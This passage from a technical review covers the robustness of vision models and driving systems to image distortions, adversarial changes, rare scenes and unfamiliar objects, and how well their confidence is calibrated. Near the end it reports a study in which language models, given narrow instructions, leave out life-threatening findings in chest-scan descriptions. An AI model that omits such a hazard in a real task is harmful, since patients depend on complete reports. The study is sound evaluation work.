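Azulay and Weiss trace the effect to a step in which many networks save computation by keeping only some positions between layers, for example every second one. If a unit responds only when an ear is exactly at its centre, the response is kept when the ear is at an even pixel position and discarded when it is at an odd one. In one network, these steps together reduce the number of positions by a factor of 60 in each direction, so the output is certain to stay the same for only one in 3,600 possible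 shifts. Smoothing the internal values before discarding positions helps, as does training on more shifted pictures, but neither solves the problem.

Logan Engstrom and colleagues had earlier searched for shifts and rotations that would fool a network, so their results describe the worst case. Azulay and Weiss applied a fixed one-pixel change without searching, so their rates describe average behaviour. Hendrycks and Dietterich extended the idea with ImageNet-P, a set of short sequences in which a picture slowly slides, rotates, tilts or changes in some other way. They counted how often a network's answer changed between neighbouring frames and found networks surprisingly unstable.

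### Models trained on hundreds of millions of pictures

The networks in these early tests had learned from about 1.3 million labelled pictures. Developers now often start from a foundation model, which has learned from far more. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six of these models in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*. Four belong to OpenAI's CLIP family, which learned from 400 million pictures paired with text. The other two belong to Meta's DINOv2 family, which learned from 142 million unlabelled pictures.

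These models turn a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that other software uses to classify the picture or estimate distances. Each embedding is a point on a sphere of radius 1. Liu and colleagues altered pictures in nine ways, at five settings each, and measured how widely each picture's embeddings spread. Their preferred measure is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all of a picture's embeddings. It is 0 if the alteration has no effect and 1 if the embeddings lie evenly around the sphere. A simpler measure uses only the largest angle between two embeddings, but it gives 0.75 rather than 1 for three embeddings spaced evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart.

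Transformers, networks that compare all parts of a picture with one another, were more stable than ResNets of similar size under every alteration. Size had no consistent effect. The larger DINOv2 model was more stable than the smaller one, but larger CLIP models were generally less stable. The two families also had different weak points. For a CLIP and a DINOv2 model of the same design and size, the average radius was 0.084 for CLIP and 0.038 for DINOv2 under JPEG compression, but 0.108 for CLIP and 0.146 for DINOv2 under defocus.

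Liu and colleagues then built a classifier on the most accurate model from each family. The CLIP classifier picks the class whose written name has the embedding most similar to the picture's. The DINOv2 classifier has one extra layer, trained on labelled pictures. They tested both on ImageNet and on Food101, a collection of pictures of 101 dishes:

| Alteration | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
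|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% | 87.4% | 91.2% |
| Brightness | 66.3% | 85.7% | 88.4% | 90.8% |
| Contrast | 67.3% | 86.4% | 90.9% | 91.8% |
| Defocus | 60.1% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 87.0% |
| Elastic distortion | 63.5% | 85.0% | 87.2% | 89.6% |
| Fog | 66.0% | 86.1% | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0% | 85.7% | 86.6% | 89.7% |
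| Glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% | 82.9% | 87.3% |

Liu and colleagues call the models generally non-robust. That seems too strong for DINOv2 on ImageNet, where the nine alterations lowered accuracy by an average of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for CLIP. The comparison favours DINOv2, because its classifier was trained on labelled pictures and CLIP's was not. However, a loss of a few points can mean many more errors when a classifier starts out accurate. On Food101, frost raised the DINOv2 classifier's error rate from 5.9 to 15.0 percent, about two and a half times. The figures also average over weak and strong settings, so the strongest settings probably reduce accuracy more than the table shows.

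Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the embeddings spread further. Developers can measure the spread without labels, so they could use it to estimate how much an alteration will reduce a system's accuracy on pictures from their own cameras. The estimate is approximate. For example, defocus spread CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet pictures the most, but glass blur reduced its accuracy more. The alterations also worsened estimates of distance in indoor scenes, which robots need.

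### People, obstacles and streets

Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018), in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, ran similar tests on software that detects people. Haze hides distant objects more than near ones, and defocus also depends on distance. The team therefore used distances from a stereo camera to simulate both effects more realistically than an even layer of fog or blur would. Some detectors failed badly after changes that a person could barely notice.

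A person detector scores each possible person in a picture and reports those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more people but raises more false alarms. To still find the person in the pictures most affected by moderate haze or blur, one detector would have needed a threshold so low that false alarms rose by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. If it could previously find the person with one false alarm per 1,000 pictures, it would now raise between one and 100 per picture. These were the most extreme examples, so they don't show how often a detector fails this badly.

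Lidar software can be just as sensitive. In early 2018, software testers examined the program that finds obstacles in Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. The program first discards laser points outside the road and junctions, and then runs a deep network on the rest. Extra points outside the road should therefore never make an obstacle on the road disappear. The testers added random points there to 1,000 recorded frames at a time, and checked whether the program found fewer obstacles than before:

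| Random points added | Frames with fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% |

A frame normally contains more than 100,000 points, so even 1,000 extra points add less than 1 percent. In one frame, the software stopped detecting a pedestrian after the testers added ten points. They later found that a single point was enough to cause 24 of the 27 failures seen with ten points. Baidu's engineers confirmed that this could happen and suggested training the software on such altered frames.

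The test could miss some errors and overstate the importance of others. A program that lost one obstacle and falsely detected another would have passed, because the testers compared only the totals. Some of the lost obstacles may never have existed, since the frames had no labels to check against. The testers also left out the later stage that follows obstacles from frame to frame, which might have kept track of an obstacle that briefly went undetected. In *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023) found inconsistent results in Apollo's camera software too, when they changed the brightness in parts of a scene.

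More recent tests on street scenes also show large losses. Some driving software labels every pixel as road, person, car and so on. Researchers score it by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area, then averaging over the classes. Yang and colleagues report that DeepLabV3+, a widely used design, scored 78.6 percent on clean Cityscapes pictures and 36.2 percent on computer-corrupted versions. On real photographs taken in bad conditions, it scored 62.1 percent in fog, 48.0 in rain, 44.8 in snow and 14.6 at night. ImageNet-C has no night scenes, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how well software will work at night, the hardest condition in these tests.

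*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) also describes the networks in driver-assistance systems as highly sensitive to noise and changes in lighting. But tests on recorded pictures have proved a poor way to find failures of a whole driving system, because the network's output has no effect on the next picture. In a moving car, a steering error changes what the camera records next, so small errors can build up or correct themselves.

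### Accuracy under deliberate attack

For deliberate attacks, researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier gets right under every change up to a stated size. They cannot try every change, so for each picture they search for one that causes an error, then count the pictures for which they find none. The result is an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better search might find more errors.

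A figure for robust accuracy means little without the size of the changes. Goodfellow and colleagues used a one-step attack that changed every pixel value by 0.25, and showed that one digit-recognition network's robust accuracy was at most 10.6 percent for changes of that size. Szegedy and colleagues computed far smaller changes that reduced robust accuracy to zero on the photographs they tried.

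Figures for defended networks need more caution, because their developers may have tested them only against attacks they knew. Hendrycks and Dietterich observed in 2019 that new attacks had quickly broken many new defences, with some exceptions for small pictures. One of the broken defences, adversarial logit pairing, trains a network to give similar scores to a picture and its attacked version. Yet it made networks considerably more stable on ImageNet-P, so a defence that fails against an attacker can still help with ordinary changes.

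Rankings can also differ between the two kinds of test. Transformers were the more stable type in Liu and colleagues' study, but they can be more vulnerable to attack. In one experiment, invisible changes to the right side of a picture altered which objects a detector found on the left. Transformer-based detectors were more susceptible to this than YOLOv5, an older type of detector. Because transformers compare all parts of a picture with one another, a change in one corner can affect the output everywhere.

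### Training on altered pictures

The obvious remedy is to train on the kind of change that causes errors. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) did this with a transformer already trained to classify ImageNet. They further trained separate copies of it on 10,000 pictures with one strength of blur or noise (ordinary blur and noise, despite the word "adversarial" in the title). On new blurred pictures, accuracy rose from 64.9 percent to 72.5 percent after training on weak blur and 75.3 percent after training on strong blur.

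Training on blurred pictures improved accuracy on noisy ones little or not at all, and vice versa. Accuracy on clean pictures barely changed in either case. The researchers tested on 1,000 new pictures, so chance could shift an accuracy by a percentage point or two and hide small effects. But the result agrees with older work cited by Hendrycks and Dietterich, in which training on one type of blur did not help with other types.

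Developers who know which distortion to expect can train a network for it. In *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026) start with two copies of the same trained network. One copy stays fixed and processes clean pictures, while the other learns to produce the same internal values from distorted versions. They train a separate network for each distortion, such as the removal of 90 percent of the pixels. This could suit a microscope with a known defect. In a car, the software would also have to identify the distortion before it could choose the right network, and several distortions may occur at once.

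Broader training methods carry over better. AugMix combines several altered versions of a training picture, and Mixup blends two different pictures. The modern recipe in the table below uses stronger alterations and better settings for the training process. "Suppress and Diversify", the method that gives Yang and colleagues' paper its title, keeps the parts of the network that respond most steadily to corrupted pictures and replaces the others with altered copies of them. The last column gives the error score on a second collection of computer-made corruptions:

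| Network or training method | Accuracy on clean pictures | mCE on ImageNet-C | mCE on second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 75.7% | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| Mixup | 76.7% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 80.7% | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| The same with Suppress and Diversify | 79.5% | 61.5 | 65.0 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern recipe | 84.0% | 53.6 | 53.1 |

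AugMix, Mixup and the modern recipe improved clean accuracy and the scores on both ImageNet-C and the second collection. The gains on the second collection make it less likely that the methods merely suit ImageNet-C. Suppress and Diversify is less convincing in this respect, because it lowered the ImageNet-C score by 5.0 but the score on the second collection by only 1.1. It also reduced clean accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

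It isn't clear from the table whether ConvNeXt does better because of its size or its design. Larger models aren't always more stable, since the larger CLIP models were generally less stable than the smaller ones. More training data doesn't always help either. CLIP was trained on nearly three times as many pictures as DINOv2, but its classifier lost more accuracy in every row of the ImageNet results.

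Training networks to resist deliberate attacks has had modest effects on how well they handle common corruptions. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, one such method raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2 to 41.1 percent. Ford and colleagues' attack-resistant digit network handled noise no better, and such training may also reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. On present evidence, it is worthwhile mainly where attacks are likely.

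### Robustness that training loses

Part of the problem may arise during training. Throughout the training of a small network, ResNet-18, Yang and colleagues compared the values its layers computed from clean pictures with those from corrupted versions. In the layers nearest the input, the two sets of values were most alike early on. They then grew less alike, especially for severe corruptions, even as the network became more accurate on clean pictures.

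To check whether this mattered for the finished network, Yang and colleagues copied the shallow layers from different points in training, froze them, and retrained the remaining layers. When the frozen layers came from an early point, changes to the input affected the network's loss less. They then developed two training methods based on this result. One freezes the shallow layers early, and the other resets them to an earlier state and then lets them change only slowly. Freezing raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2 to 42.5 percent, and resetting raised it to 43.1 percent.

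It isn't clear that the shallow layers learn something valuable and then forget it. Yang and colleagues froze them at various points between the start of training and epoch 40 (an epoch is one pass through the training pictures). Freezing helped at every point, and slightly more the earlier they did it. If layers frozen before they learn anything work as well as layers frozen a little later, the benefit may come partly from forcing the rest of the network to work with simple, fixed inputs.

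The gain also comes with lower scores on clean pictures. When Yang and colleagues added their two methods to five established ways of training, nine of the ten combinations lost between 1.9 and 2.6 percentage points on clean ImageNet pictures. For the object detector YOLOv5, the score rose from 19.9 to 24.3 on corrupted pictures but fell from 39.8 to 37.9 on clean ones.

The method helped much less on real photographs of fog, night, rain and snow than on computer-made corruptions of street scenes, so the artificial tests alone would have overstated its benefit on the road. DeepLabV3+'s score rose from 36.2 to 39.9 percent on the corruptions. On the real photographs, its average rose only from 42.4 to 42.5 percent, and its score in rain fell from 48.0 to 47.2. A second design gained 3.1 points on the corruptions and 0.7 on the real photographs.

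Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, also intervene early in training, but they do so by changing the pictures. They start with heavily blurred pictures and gradually make them sharper, imitating the way a newborn's poor vision improves over the first years. In one schedule of 200 epochs, the network trains on strong blur for 13 epochs, mostly on weaker blur for 27, and mostly on clear pictures for the remaining 160. Some blurred pictures remain until the end because the network otherwise quickly loses its ability to handle them.

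Blurring the pictures at the start of training lowered the average error by up to 8.30 percent on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and 4.43 percent on a corrupted subset of ImageNet. It helped with most of the 15 corruption types, which did not include the Gaussian blur used in training, so the gain generalized further than in Gao and colleagues' test. Earlier researchers had warned that starting with blurred pictures does lasting damage to a network. Raj and colleagues found that accuracy on clean pictures did fall slightly, but they consider that a good trade for the added stability.

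### People on the same pictures

People can't see the one-pixel shifts, so they have no trouble with them. They also do better than networks on stronger changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite experiments in which people recognised noisy or blurred pictures more accurately than networks that had trained on the same kind of noise or blur. In another experiment they cite, people and networks made different errors on distorted pictures. A person checking a network's doubtful answers can therefore catch some of its mistakes.

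People differ more from networks in how well they handle changes they have never practised on. Someone who applies a new colour filter to a photo still recognises everyone in it. Gao and colleagues' transformer had learned to read blurred pictures but barely improved on noisy ones. People also fail when a picture loses too much information, and a night scene that a network misclassifies may be hard for a driver too. A fair comparison has to test people and networks on the same pictures, but most of the benchmarks here report no human score.

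### Worst cases and ordinary use

Lohn objects that worst-case tests reveal little about ordinary use, because fog and dirt aren't designed to exploit a network's weaknesses. The geometry of high-dimensional pictures supports him for changes to individual pixels. In Sutton and colleagues' tests, random changes rarely altered the answer even on pictures where a smaller deliberate change did, so a camera will hardly ever produce an attacker's pattern by chance. Adversarial logit pairing also shows that a defence can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

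However, many of the results above don't depend on an attacker. Azulay and Weiss didn't search for harmful shifts, and Apollo's testers placed their laser points at random. The network errors on ImageNet-C come from ordinary noise, blur and weather effects. Ford and colleagues' formula also links attacks to random noise, since a network that misclassifies some noisy copies of a picture usually misclassifies other images much closer to the original. An attack can therefore reveal a weakness that also causes errors in random noise, even if the attacker's exact pattern never occurs.

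Worst cases matter most when an input can vary in only a few ways. The pixel values in a picture can combine in so many ways that a car will encounter only a tiny fraction of them. But a road sign can vary in position, size and brightness, and all three can change as a car approaches it. A camera that takes ten pictures a second records 30 pictures in a three-second approach. If the classifier misreads the sign at one particular size and position, the car may well encounter that case on an ordinary drive. The effect of the error depends on whether the car acts on that one picture or combines it with the other 29.

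## Experiments with rare and unfamiliar scenes

To test software on unusual scenes instead of altered pictures, researchers have to stage the scenes, render them on a computer or search for them in recordings. Each method leaves out some cases, which affects what the test scores mean.

### Odd poses, odd settings and selected failures

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built the image collection ObjectNet by having people photograph household objects at home in assigned rooms, rotations and viewpoints, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. Networks trained on ImageNet lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on these pictures. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered 3D models of familiar objects in random poses. A standard classifier that recognised the objects in their usual positions got 97 percent of the random poses wrong, though many of those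 poses seldom occur in real life.

To build the ImageNet-A test set, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) searched websites for photographs of 200 ImageNet classes and kept only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Another network, DenseNet-121, got about 2 percent of them right.

Later models closed much of the gap. In 2021, OpenAI compared its largest CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that was equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. CLIP got 72.3 percent of ObjectNet right, and the ResNet got 32.6 percent. On ImageNet-A, the figures were 77.1 and 2.7 percent. Odd poses remained more of a problem. Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks on rendered objects and found that accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 percentage points when the objects were in unusual orientations. The best network, which had trained on a very large collection, lost 14.5 points.

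ImageNet-A makes the network used to select its pictures look worse than it is. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 pictures are too hard for a certain network design, and that each trained copy also gets a random half of another 3,000 wrong. The first copy fails on 2,500 pictures. If those pictures become the test, its accuracy is zero by construction. A second copy, trained the same way, gets 750 of them right, or 30 percent, although it is no better than the first. Selecting failures also raises the share of wrongly labelled pictures. If 100 of the hard pictures are counted as failures only because their labels are wrong, they make up 1 percent of the collection but 4 percent of the failures.

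DenseNet-121 was not used to select the pictures in ImageNet-A and still misclassified almost all of them, so the networks of that period shared weaknesses. But CLIP's lead of 74 points on ImageNet-A exaggerates the progress, because the pictures were chosen because a ResNet misclassified them. Its lead of 40 points on ObjectNet is better evidence of progress.

### Finding rare scenes in driving logs

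Waymo's long-tail dataset (*WOD-E2E*, 2025) contains 4,021 recorded segments, about 12 hours, of situations that occur with a frequency below 0.03 percent. *HERMES* (2026), which builds on the dataset, lists vulnerable road users, hidden objects and unusual behaviour among the things it contains. If the 0.03 percent refers to driving time, 12 hours of such scenes correspond to at least 40,000 hours of driving, or a million miles at 25 miles per hour. Several responses to an odd situation may be equally good, so Waymo scores a planned path using human raters' preferences.

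*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger collection of scenes, taken from driving logs that engineers at Motional, a developer of driverless cars, had already filtered. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that handles both pictures and text, graded more than 100,000 clips of 30 seconds on a scale from 1 to 10, using front-camera footage at one frame per second. Grades of 1 or 2 mean routine driving, 5 or 6 mean that something unusual made the car clearly adjust, and 9 or 10 mean an imminent collision or a highly atypical hazard. People then checked the clips graded 5 or higher and accepted 81.72 percent. The final collection has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston.

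This procedure has the opposite bias to ImageNet-A's. If Gemini doesn't detect anything unusual in a clip, it gives the clip a low grade and no person sees it. The 81.72 percent therefore measures how often Gemini's selections were good, but not how many scenes it missed. The collection probably contains too few of the scenes that are hardest for models like Gemini.

The grading also requires the car to have changed its behaviour, for example by braking or changing lanes. This sensibly excludes clips in which a strange object doesn't matter. It can also exclude clips in which the car should have reacted to a hazard but didn't, which is the kind of failure a safety engineer most wants to find.

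Most of the selected scenes are only moderately difficult. Of the clips, 81.3 percent have a grade of 5 or 6, and 0.4 percent have a grade of 9 or 10. The test set has 1,000 clips in about the same proportions, so about four of them show the most extreme events.

### How models score on the long tail

Huang and colleagues tested models with 16,437 questions about the test clips. Fine-tuning, in the table below, means further training on the collection's training clips. The figures are the shares of multiple-choice questions answered correctly:

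| Model | Positions and distances | Motion | What the car should do | Risk of other actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.2% | 72.9% | 54.9% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.6% | 72.0% | 52.6% | 56.0% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 41.5% | 68.8% | 49.1% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.2% | 71.8% | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 92.0% | 92.1% | 70.0% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.8% | 48.3% | 42.6% | 47.5% |
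| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 92.5% | 92.2% | 78.4% | 83.3% |

The models did much worse when they had to give exact numbers. Without fine-tuning, none of them located objects correctly more than 3 percent of the time, and the best fine-tuned model managed 52.2 percent. They did even worse at predicting where things would move. Only 0.2 percent of the best model's predictions were within a metre of the true path on average over five seconds, and its average error was 16 metres.

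Fine-tuning helps a great deal, but some of the gain may come from learning the wording and labeling conventions of this collection. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the labels for what the car should do, using recordings of what happened next. Reviewers agreed with 84.69 percent of the drafts and corrected the rest. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that human checking can't remove all the bias introduced by drafting labels this way.

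They also had driving systems plan a path for the next five seconds. The score multiplies three parts:

score = (no collision) × (stays on the road) × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × likeness to the human driver)

| System | Trained on these clips? | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | No | 50.5 |
| UniAD | Yes | 55.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | Yes | 57.9 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 59.1 |
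| nuVLA, recorded paths only | Yes | 65.0 |
| nuVLA, paths and reasoning labels | Yes | 73.1 |

The best system lost most of its points for driving differently from the person, which isn't always dangerous. But its collision score was 96.25, so if a collision gives a clip a zero, about one path in 27 led to a collision that was the car's fault. The other road users repeated their recorded movements, so the test can't show whether the car would have recovered from a mistake or made it worse.

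### Work zones as several rarities at once

Work zones make up a large share of Huang and colleagues' collection. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) explains why work zones are a good test. They contain rare objects such as arrow boards and one-off signs, rare layouts such as lane closures that contradict the map, and rare behaviour such as a worker directing traffic with a paddle. They are also common enough to study, and driverless cars still have trouble in them on real roads.

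Ghosh and colleagues turned dashcam videos from 17 American cities into 3D scenes for a driving simulator. They worked out the scale by matching video frames to Google Street View pictures with known positions, then located the objects and added a public road map. The resulting benchmark, ROADWork4D, has 4,244 scenes. To find reconstruction errors, they replayed each human driver's path in the simulator and kept the 2,201 scenes where the path scored above 90 out of 100.

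They then ran planners, programs that choose the car's path, on those scenes. The planners had learned or been tuned on ordinary driving:

| Planner | Score | Score if any mapped lane is allowed | Score without other traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF (learned) | 17.7 | 22.9 | 18.3 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 24.0 | 30.9 | 32.2 |
| Pluto (learned) | 32.7 | 43.0 | 31.0 |
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 53.0 | 57.4 | 56.4 |
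| Pluto with added rules | 57.5 | 68.8 | 62.2 |

Removing all the traffic helped only a little, so the layout of the work zones seems to be the main difficulty. Even the better planners often failed to make the lane changes that the cones required. Among the learned planners, PlanTF barely moved forward, while Diffusion Planner collided with something in 51.8 percent of the scenes. PlanTF improved after training on work zones from a single city, and further with more cities.

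The simulator gave every planner the true positions of all objects, so none of these failures come from poor recognition. A car with a perfect detector could still drive badly through a work zone. The first score also penalizes a planner for leaving the lanes that the human driver used, even if its route is safe.

Recognition also introduces errors. In a separate test, Ghosh and colleagues gave a 3D detector each object's location in the picture and measured how well it placed the object in space. It scored 0.33 out of 1 for barrels and 0.13 for cones, and adding laser measurements barely improved the scores.

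The benchmark also leaves out some of the hardest scenes. The videos show daytime driving in good weather. The check on the human driver's path can also reject a correct reconstruction of a dangerous situation, because the simulator's score penalises hard braking and near misses. Ghosh and colleagues note that they would most like to keep such events.

### Objects that have no class

A classifier that has no class for a sofa can still be useful if it flags the sofa as unfamiliar. Anomaly segmentation attempts this by scoring how unlikely each pixel is to belong to a known class. Researchers often choose the score threshold that catches 95 percent of the pixels on unfamiliar objects, then count how many ordinary pixels it also flags.

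On a set of road pictures in the benchmark *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan and colleagues, 2021), thresholding the standard softmax score wrongly flagged about 72 percent of the ordinary pixels as unfamiliar. By 2023, a method called RbA had reduced this to under 5 percent, after training on street scenes with unrelated objects pasted in. But 5 percent of a 1,280 by 720 picture is still about 46,000 pixels, and a car that braked for every flagged patch would brake constantly.

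Tests like this also lose value when developers train on the same objects. *UniUGP* (2025), a driving system from ByteDance, uses several collections of road anomalies for both training and testing. Good results on new pictures from those collections are useful, but they are weak evidence of how the system will handle objects that no collection contains.

### Failing to recognise and failing to mention

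A model can also omit a hazard that it is able to report. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) compares this to a well-known experiment in which people counting basketball passes fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. In June 2026, Shin gave four language models 64 written descriptions of chest scans. Each described a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart.

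Every model received each description three times, each time with a different instruction. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When told to report only the nodule, they never mentioned the dangerous finding. The most realistic instruction asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule without forbidding mention of other findings, and the models differed widely in how often they reported the dangerous one.

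Shin ran a similar test with pictures. He pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw. The table shows how often each model reported the dangerous finding or the star:

| Model | Finding, when asked about the nodule | Star, when counting ribs | Star, when describing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | 79% |
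| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 54% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 50% | 79% |

More capable models didn't always do better. On 24 of the text scenarios, GPT-5 never reported the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction, although only nine usable pairs of answers remained for the work-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it at most 9 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it between 83 and 96 percent of the time.

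The effect was weaker for driving. Shin wrote 36 scenarios with a vehicle ahead and a separate hazard, such as a child entering the road. The models still mentioned the hazard in 58 to 97 percent of cases when asked about the vehicle ahead, and in 8 to 33 percent when told to report only that vehicle. Shin suggests that obvious dangers are harder to suppress.

One objection is that a model told to mention only the nodule is following instructions when it leaves out everything else. Shin replies that the people in the gorilla experiment were also following instructions, and that the patient is harmed either way. This reply is more convincing when the model is asked for an ordinary work-up than when it is told to mention nothing else.

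The study has practical limits too. Shin worked alone and used two language models to judge the answers. Their judgments agreed closely, but they received only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, so they could miss a finding mentioned later. When Shin repeated the work-up test three weeks later with complete answers, the two OpenAI models reported the finding about 20 percent of the time instead of 8 or 9 percent. Two of the twelve chest images were not X-rays and two others were duplicates, but removing them changed the results little. GPT-4o also reported an added object in 36 percent of images that had none, so its 96 percent score somewhat overstates its ability to detect one.

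The written scenarios name the dangerous finding, so they hardly test recognition. They do show that a model's failure to mention a hazard is poor evidence that it can't recognise the hazard. More training pictures may help a model that can't recognise a hazard, but they won't help one that leaves the hazard out because of the question's wording.

A second check may help in that case. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each of GPT-4o mini's nodule reports, along with the original description, and asked what critical findings were missing. The reporting rate rose from 0 to 100 percent on 24 scenarios, though by the rule of three, a sample that small shows only that the miss rate is probably below about 12 percent. The second model also raised three false alerts on 24 other scenarios that had no dangerous finding.

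### Whether broad training helps with novelty

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that reasoning is replacing perception as the main obstacle for driverless cars. A model with general knowledge could see a ball roll into the road and infer that a child may follow, even if no training clip showed this. *UniUGP* similarly attributes failures in rare scenes partly to limited knowledge of the world.

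The results on ObjectNet and odd poses support the value of broad training, but a training set of hundreds of millions of web pictures probably includes many chairs lying on their sides. Broad training certainly makes fewer things unfamiliar. These results may not show whether it also helps with things that are still unfamiliar.

Huang and colleagues' results give less support to relying on general knowledge alone. After fine-tuning on driving clips, the small model Qwen3.5-4B beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in all four groups of questions, usually by a wide margin. Alpamayo-1.5, the one driving system in their comparison that hadn't trained on the clips, had the lowest planning score. Differences in the cameras may explain some of that gap.

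Training with added written labels that explain the scene, the decision and the alternatives raised nuVLA's planning score from 65.0 to 73.1, with the same clips and the same design. Writing out its reasoning while driving didn't help. A version that did this scored 70.2 and took 1.7 seconds per plan, while a comparable version without written reasoning scored 70.9 and took 0.2 seconds. At 54 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 26 metres in 1.7 seconds and 3 metres in 0.2 seconds. Yu and colleagues call this conflict between careful reasoning and quick reactions unresolved.

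A better test of novelty would be to remove one kind of event from training and then test the model on it. Huang and colleagues came closest when they limited work zones to 20 percent of the training clips, which lowered nuVLA's score from 73.1 to 68.1. This suggests that training on work zones matters even for a model with broad pretraining, but the limit also reduced the total number of clips, so the cause of the drop isn't certain.

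### Known and unknown rarities

For most of these collections, people decided in advance what would count as unusual. Gemini, for example, sorted its clips using a list of twelve kinds of rare situation, such as animals on the road and emergency vehicles, plus "other". A private test set stops developers from memorising the clips, but they can still prepare for the kinds of situation on the list.

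Some programs search for rare scenes without a list. Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, applied one to 100 hours of driving in Europe, cut into six-second windows. The program repeatedly splits the windows at random, for instance by speed, until each one is alone. An unusual window tends to end up alone after fewer splits. If h is the average number of splits a window needs and c is the number expected for a typical one, its anomaly score is

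score = 2^(−h/c)

A typical window scores 0.5, and one that needs half as many splits scores 0.71.

To test the program, however, Le and colleagues had to write a list of rules for what should count as an anomaly, such as severe rain on a dry road or a likely collision within two seconds. They acknowledge that the rules miss many real anomalies, and the program gets no credit for finding those. The program also works from the output of the car's own detectors, so an object that they all miss may leave no trace in the data.

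A benchmark score can't be read as a success rate on the road, even for known kinds of event, because the benchmark may contain them in different proportions. Suppose a system handles 99 percent of work zones and 50 percent of encounters with animals. If nine in ten test clips show work zones and the rest show animals, it scores 94 percent. On country roads where the proportions are reversed, it would handle 55 percent of work zones and animal encounters combined.

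Researchers can't correct the proportions of kinds of event they don't know about. With a complete log of a fleet's surprises, they can at least estimate the total probability of the kinds not yet seen, because the log records how many kinds have turned up only once. They can't make this estimate from a benchmark, because its makers chose how many examples of each kind to include. Researchers could test how a system copes with something new to it by removing one kind of event from its training data, but they can only remove kinds they already know about.

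## Experiments on confidence and abstention

Developers can't train a system on every rare or distorted input, but they could still use it safely if its confidence fell whenever its answers became unreliable. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that modern networks were overconfident and that temperature scaling largely corrected this on familiar data. In 2019, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested temperature scaling on shifted inputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method often failed in those tests after even a moderate shift.

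### Why a fixed correction fails

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw scores by a number T, which developers choose to give the right classes the highest likelihood on held-out pictures. Suppose a classifier has two classes and its raw scores always differ by 4, so its confidence is always 0.98, but only 90 percent of its answers are right. The best T is 1.82, because it shrinks the gap to 4/1.82, or about 2.2, which gives a confidence of 0.90.

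Suppose haze lowers the accuracy to 60 percent while the raw scores still differ by 4. The corrected confidence stays at 0.90. Lowering it to 0.60 would require a T of about 10, and developers can't find that value without labelled hazy pictures.

To build a deep ensemble, developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights, then average their softmax outputs. On a clear picture of a forest, three networks might give "forest" scores of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96, which average to 0.96. On a hazy one, they might give 0.95, 0.30 and 0.70, which average to 0.65, well below the first network's score. The method depends on the networks giving different outputs when they are wrong, so it can't help if they all make the same confident mistake.

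### Satellite pictures under cloud, noise and blur

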